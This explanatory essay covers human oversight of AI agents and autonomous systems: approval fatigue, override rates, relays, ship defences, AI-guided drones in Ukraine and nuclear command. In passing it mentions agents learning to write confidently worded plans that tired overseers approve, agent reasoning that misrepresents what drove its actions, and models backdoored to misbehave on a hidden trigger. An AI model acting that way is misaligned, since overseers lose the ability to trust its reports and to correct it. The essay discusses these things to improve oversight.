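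Operators need to rehearse using a stop control because stopping a process halfway can leave equipment in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. Suppose software is rerouting power and an operator stops it after one breaker has opened but before another has closed. The operator must know which steps have taken effect and how to complete or reverse them manually. A useful drill therefore starts partway through a sequence like this, without warning, and measures how long the operator takes to restore a safe state. Drills take staff time and add risks when run on live equipment, so a utility would run most of them on a simulator. None of the experiments above tested how often staff need to practise.

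### When the tool is an agent

An agent may search, calculate, discard options and call other programs dozens of times before a person sees anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that this makes oversight harder and wears down the people who do it. Users must do their own task while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, they also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

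Training agents on users' approvals may create a further problem. A tired overseer approves whatever plan is short and confidently worded, so training makes the agent's plans shorter and more confidently worded without making them more correct. Developers can avoid this by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

Some object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to evaluate the results a search engine returns, but must authorise the actions an agent takes. They draw on decades of automation research, but much of their evidence about agents comes from programmers' accounts, and they have not tested their remedies together. Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is plausible for someone who approves actions all day, but less certain for certified operators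 who still do part of the work by hand.

Asking for approval at every step would worsen approval fatigue, so designers have to identify which steps need it. A reasonable test is whether a competent person could have chosen differently and changed the outcome. Fetching a voltage reading doesn't meet that test, but many steps that look like routine analysis do.

| What the agent does | The decision inside it | How people can keep it |
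|---|---|---|
| Defines the problem | Whether low cost or spare capacity comes first; whether to destroy an enemy unit or delay it | The decision's owner states the goal and limits |
| Chooses scenarios and sources | Which storms or faults to test; which sensors to ignore | An expert approves the selection |
| Discards options | What counts as too risky or impractical | The screen lists discarded options with reasons |
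| Ranks the rest | How much cost, delay or civilian harm to accept | The owner sets the weights beforehand |
| Gathers more information | Whether to move a drone, which may alert the enemy or leave another area unwatched | A person approves the move |
| Stops searching | How much evidence is enough | The owner sets the threshold beforehand |

The choice of scenarios is easy to overlook. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* notes that grid studies require engineers to test different scenarios and sets of hypotheses, and predicts that agents will explore more of them than people can manually. This is useful, but an engineer who receives only the conclusion cannot tell whether the agent left out a storm that would have overloaded the line.

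People can assess a situation correctly and still follow incorrect AI output when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast scans alongside incorrect AI risk estimates. Among the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. An air-defence officer could likewise identify an aircraft correctly and then accept a bad recommendation about how to respond, so tests should measure identification and the choice of response separately.

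Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together. This approach works for drafts and simulations, which people can discard, but not for a drone flight or a breaker that has already opened.

### Training, workload and freedom to disagree

Trained people can still be misled by wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given AI suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse than those given correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage. CSET recommends exams for operators of decision-support systems involved in lethal operations, regular certification of whole units, and an officer in each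 unit who records errors and reports them upwards. Certifying the unit makes sense because a well-trained operator can still fail if the team passes on labels that no one has checked.

Even competent reviewers can miss errors when they have too much to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers. These workshops on grading show what reviewers want, but not which arrangement catches the most errors. Targeting staff could divide their time the same way, but they would still need to check some apparently easy cases,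 where an unfamiliar error could go unnoticed.

People also need to be able to disagree without penalty. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, 47.9% of participants would follow a radiologist who considered a finding less serious than the AI did, compared with 64.5% for one who considered it more serious. An officer who overrules a "hostile" label may expect similar treatment, because a mistake would look like personal recklessness, whereas an officer who followed the label could blame the system. Many interfaces could reduce this pressure by making the two choices equally easy, with a short reason required for both or for neither, instead of only for rejecting the advice. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit from approval, which would rule out a planner whose performance rating depends on the number of targets approved.

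### What logs and override rates reveal

A log that records only "approved, 14:32" cannot show whether the person had a real choice. An investigator also needs the software's version, the evidence the person opened and the screen as it appeared at the time, including the order of the options, the age of the data and any options the software had discarded. The log should also record the person's first judgement and what they changed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve the AI's written reasoning as well. That can help, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which such reasoning did not reflect what had driven an agent's actions. Investigators should therefore compare it with the raw record of what the agent did.

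The override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that people reject or change, is easy to calculate from such a log and easy to misread. Two imagined control rooms show why:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong ones the operators reject | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong ones the operators approve | 0 | 90 |

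A low override rate can occur when a good tool has attentive operators, or when a worse tool has operators who miss nine in ten of its errors. A high rate is just as ambiguous, since it can result from bad advice or from operators who distrust good advice.

Other measures help to show whether operators are checking recommendations or merely approving them. Operators have probably stopped checking if their reviews get shorter as the cases get harder, or if they stop opening the evidence when the stakes rise. An expert can re-examine a random sample of approved recommendations without seeing the original decision. Managers can also plant known errors and count how many the operators catch, provided that the system blocks any resulting action. The need to block such actions is a strong reason to plant errors in a targeting system only during exercises.

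Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often an operator catches errors. An operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Operators who know that managers rank them on the results may also learn to spot the planted errors, or reject more good advice to look vigilant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk of workplace surveillance and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives operators less reason to game the test.

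## When may a system act without waiting for a person?

An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 25 kilometres away will hit the ship in about 83 seconds. If ten arrive together and one officer spends 15 seconds reviewing each, the missiles will hit during the sixth review. The officer actually has less time than this, because interceptors need time to reach their targets. To hit a missile at least 5 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second, the ship must fire within 61 seconds of detecting it, which leaves time for four reviews.

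Three officers working in parallel could review all ten, so timing alone does not rule out human approval. But if the missiles flew three times as fast, the ship would have to fire within 17 seconds and would need ten officers, each doing one review. Extra staff would not help on a power line, because people take about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. When a tree touches the line, a protective relay has to detect the fault and trip the circuit breakers in roughly a tenth of a second, before the surge damages equipment or throws generators out of step.

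### Approving actions in advance

In such cases people can keep their authority only by deciding in advance. A common type of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current to estimate how far away a fault is. Engineers usually set it to trip immediately for faults on the nearest 80% or so of the line, and a few tenths of a second later for faults beyond that, so that the relay closest to the fault acts first. They calculate the settings for each line, and technicians test the relay before it goes into service. By choosing the settings, the engineers approve in advance every trip that fits them.

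A ship's commander can do the same with air defence, for example by letting the system fire by itself at anything that approaches faster than 200 metres a second and lower than 100 metres, in a sector with no civilian air routes. An officer turns on the automatic mode when an attack seems likely, watches the tracks and can cancel an engagement. Although the 83 seconds are too few to approve ten missiles, they may be enough for the officer to notice one track that behaves like an airliner.

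Some systems, such as relays, act before anyone can reach a switch, so a stop control can prevent only their later mistakes. Pre-authorisation therefore needs limits that work even if nobody is paying attention. It should name the person who may turn on the automatic mode and lapse after a set time or when conditions change, such as when an air route reopens. The commander still has to weigh the risk that the first missile may get through with the mode off against the risk that a crew that leaves it on all night may shoot down an unexpected aircraft.

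### Why relays and ship defences are a weak precedent

Armed forces and utilities have for decades trusted some systems to act without waiting for a person, but their record is weak evidence about systems that learn from data and work in open settings. A relay on a power line applies a rule to a few measured quantities, and an engineer can work through that rule on paper. If the relay trips by mistake, operators can usually restore the line. A ship's automatic defences work in fairly empty surroundings, against objects that few civilian craft resemble.

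Even these systems have failed in conditions their designers had not planned for. During the 2003 blackout, a relay disconnected the important Sammis–Star line in Ohio although it had no fault. The line's load was so high and its voltage so low that the relay's calculation gave the same result as it would for a distant fault. In the 1991 Gulf War, the automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

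Engineers could identify the relay setting that was responsible, and NERC later required settings that tolerate heavy loads. A learned model is harder to correct, since retraining it to remove one mistake may introduce others. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in truly new conditions an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. An attacker may also tamper with a model so that it works normally until a hidden trigger appears.

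An ISO technical report covers placing safety functions that contain no AI around AI-controlled equipment. Relays are more useful in that role than as a precedent for letting AI act without waiting for a person. For example, a grid company could let a learning system balance load within fixed limits and keep ordinary relays to disconnect any line with a fault.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

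Pilots in Ukraine fly many attack drones by radio, which the enemy can jam. Both sides therefore use what soldiers call "last mile" guidance. A pilot selects a target on the video, and the drone locks on and completes the attack even if the link fails. According to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, Russia also uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites. American Tomahawk missiles used part of this technique in the 1980s, when they matched camera images to stored pictures of the terrain.

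A drone with last-mile guidance would count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because a person chose the target. But if the link fails 600 metres from the target, that person can no longer call off the attack. At 30 metres a second, the drone flies on for 20 seconds, during which a family could drive up. An operating bound could make the drone abort if it loses the link more than a few seconds before impact.

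A drone with more autonomy killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Its Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. When it got close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall before reaching the target and exploded.

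Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's reporting, lists the evidence that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was sending radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers, and Ukrainian experts said that the one in the fatal drone held terrain images and code for recognising types of target. The code is the strongest evidence, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, but only the Ukrainian side has described the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

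According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers earlier. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, reports that a Ukrainian unit used them to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a truck in a test two years before. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, is more cautious about the deaths and traces the account to a Ukrainian drone developer, who has a commercial interest in it. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said its forces are testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

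| System | What people decide beforehand | What the machine decides | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line relay | The settings for one line | Whether the line has a fault | Before the fault occurs |
| Ship's automatic defence | Which tracks count as threats, and when the mode is on | Which tracks match | Usually when it fires |
| Drone with last-mile guidance | The particular target | How to reach it | When the link fails |
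| Drone that selects its target | The destination and the types of object to attack | Which object to hit | At launch, if it has no radio |

### Speed, jamming and frightened people

Speed is the best reason to let a system act without a person's approval, but mainly when defending against an attack, because an attacker usually chooses when to strike. The gas station in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed target, so the people who programmed the drone could have taken days to consider the strike. Speed can also matter in attack, for instance when a missile launcher is about to drive into a tunnel, but a person then has minutes rather than seconds to approve the strike.

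Jamming justifies letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but it is a weaker reason to let the drone choose the target. Radio jamming does not affect drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits their range. Autonomy also protects pilots, who have become prime targets. The enemy will adapt to it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian explainer, explains why jamming may lose its effect on AI-guided drones and describes the use of dummy targets against them.

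Those who want fewer decisions to need human approval also point out that people decide badly when they are tired or afraid. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

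Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. His story supports giving the person better evidence, but it does not prove that people judge better than machines, since every source he had was wrong or misread. No public trial seems to have compared exhausted soldiers with an autonomous weapon in the same situations, so it is unknown which would make fewer mistakes.

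Supporters of autonomy add that opponents will not wait. Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that select targets, and McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. The race is real, but the military advantage is less clear, since the drone missed its target in the best-documented case.

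Kramer also reports an argument that future weapons should be required to have AI because artillery shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they will hit. This is persuasive if an autonomous drone replaces a shell that an army would have fired anyway, but less so if cheap drones that need no pilots lead the army to attack more often.

### Misidentification and escalation

An autonomous weapon's error rate depends on where people send it. Suppose a drone searches a district containing 2 military trucks and 198 civilian vehicles. If it recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them, it will on average label about two trucks correctly and two civilian vehicles wrongly, so about half of its possible targets will be civilian. On a road that only the army uses, the same drone would make almost no such mistakes. The same problem arose in the Patriot accidents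 of 2003, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

No error rates for the drones in Ukraine are public. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia are not evidence of how often the drones misidentify targets, because the drone apparently failed to steer around a building rather than mistaking people for propane tanks. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building or flown the drone into the gas station as planned.

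There is less evidence on escalation. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information, even if no one acts with malice. In Drinkall's simulations, language models chose more harmful strikes as crises continued. But there seems to be no public case of an autonomous weapon starting or widening a war, and people can escalate quickly without one. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes how the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came to include Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan within days. Requiring a person's approval gives leaders a chance to pause, though they may not take it.

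### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that armies can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. If a highly autonomous weapon committed what would be a war crime, he argues, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned about the weapon's limits and could not predict everything it would do. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who ordered its use but did not determine which target it chose. The weapon itself cannot be held responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. The lack of anyone who can fairly be held responsible became known as the responsibility gap.

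One reply is that a commander who releases a weapon knowing that it sometimes errs accepts that risk, as an artillery officer does. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, and it works if the commander knew roughly how often the weapon errs and in what conditions. It is much less fair to blame a commander who received only a supplier's assurance. Sparrow was also writing about machines far more independent than today's drones. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the gas station, trained the software on propane tanks and launched the drone. They are to blame even if nobody ever identifies them and brings them to court.

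Human approval does not guarantee that anyone will accept responsibility either. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. But by July, the US government had still not directly accepted blame for the Minab school strike, which officials attribute to human error. The problem seems most serious when many people each make a small, reasonable contribution. One team labels the training images, another tests the model, a third updates it, and an officer launches the weapon under standing orders. Requiring a named officer to sign each activation, with the test results attached, would reduce the problem. If the results were misleading, holding that officer responsible would be unfair, and responsibility should move to whoever supplied them.

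### What the nuclear pledges leave open

Several states have said publicly that only people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision. The other five nuclear-armed states took part in neither statement. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves but have made no formal commitments. A later leader could drop the policy, and no inspector checks whether states follow it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome.

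The case for human control is unusually strong for decisions about nuclear retaliation. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders have minutes to decide, rather than the seconds available to a ship's officer under attack. A country with nuclear weapons on submarines can also retaliate after a first strike, so waiting to confirm a warning need not leave it defenceless.

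But a leader who makes the final decision may still depend on a machine for the facts. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The 2022 paper promised human involvement in actions "critical to informing" a decision as well as in carrying it out. Those actions could include judging a warning, but the paper does not define which ones are critical. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself.

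In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. His reason for doubt came from outside the system, and a summary that combined every sensor into one confidence score could have hidden it. But better software might have recognised the sunlight on clouds that caused the alarm. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

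States may also be tempted to automate more, because a threat to retaliate is more credible if no frightened leader can call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But a false alarm would be far more dangerous if no leader could stop the retaliation.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For instance, states could promise to confirm any warning with two types of sensor that share no software, and to show leaders the raw reports beside the AI's summary. These promises would be difficult to verify because no state will open its warning system to a rival. Perry World House is more hopeful about timing, as it expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly enough that agreements reached now would stay relevant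 for years.

### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Spain, Italy, Germany, France and Finland. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
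|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify targets for future air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones, and the gap was larger in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as autonomy rose, and the fully autonomous system had the least support everywhere. Still, its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

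Belief that AI benefits society predicted support best, followed by willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to support for the six uses overall, though it predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it too, but the survey cannot confirm this.

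The survey's wording limits what the results show. The autonomous lethal item described a defence system, and people might have given a lower rating to a drone that hunts for targets. The lethal "human in the loop" item mentioned only suggestions and did not state that a person must approve each attack. The survey also did not specify how much time a person would have to decide, so we don't know how many people who opposed the autonomous system would accept one on a ship with 83 seconds to stop ten missiles. It took place before the war in Iran and the reports from Zaporizhzhia, and it included no one in Ukraine, Russia or Israel.
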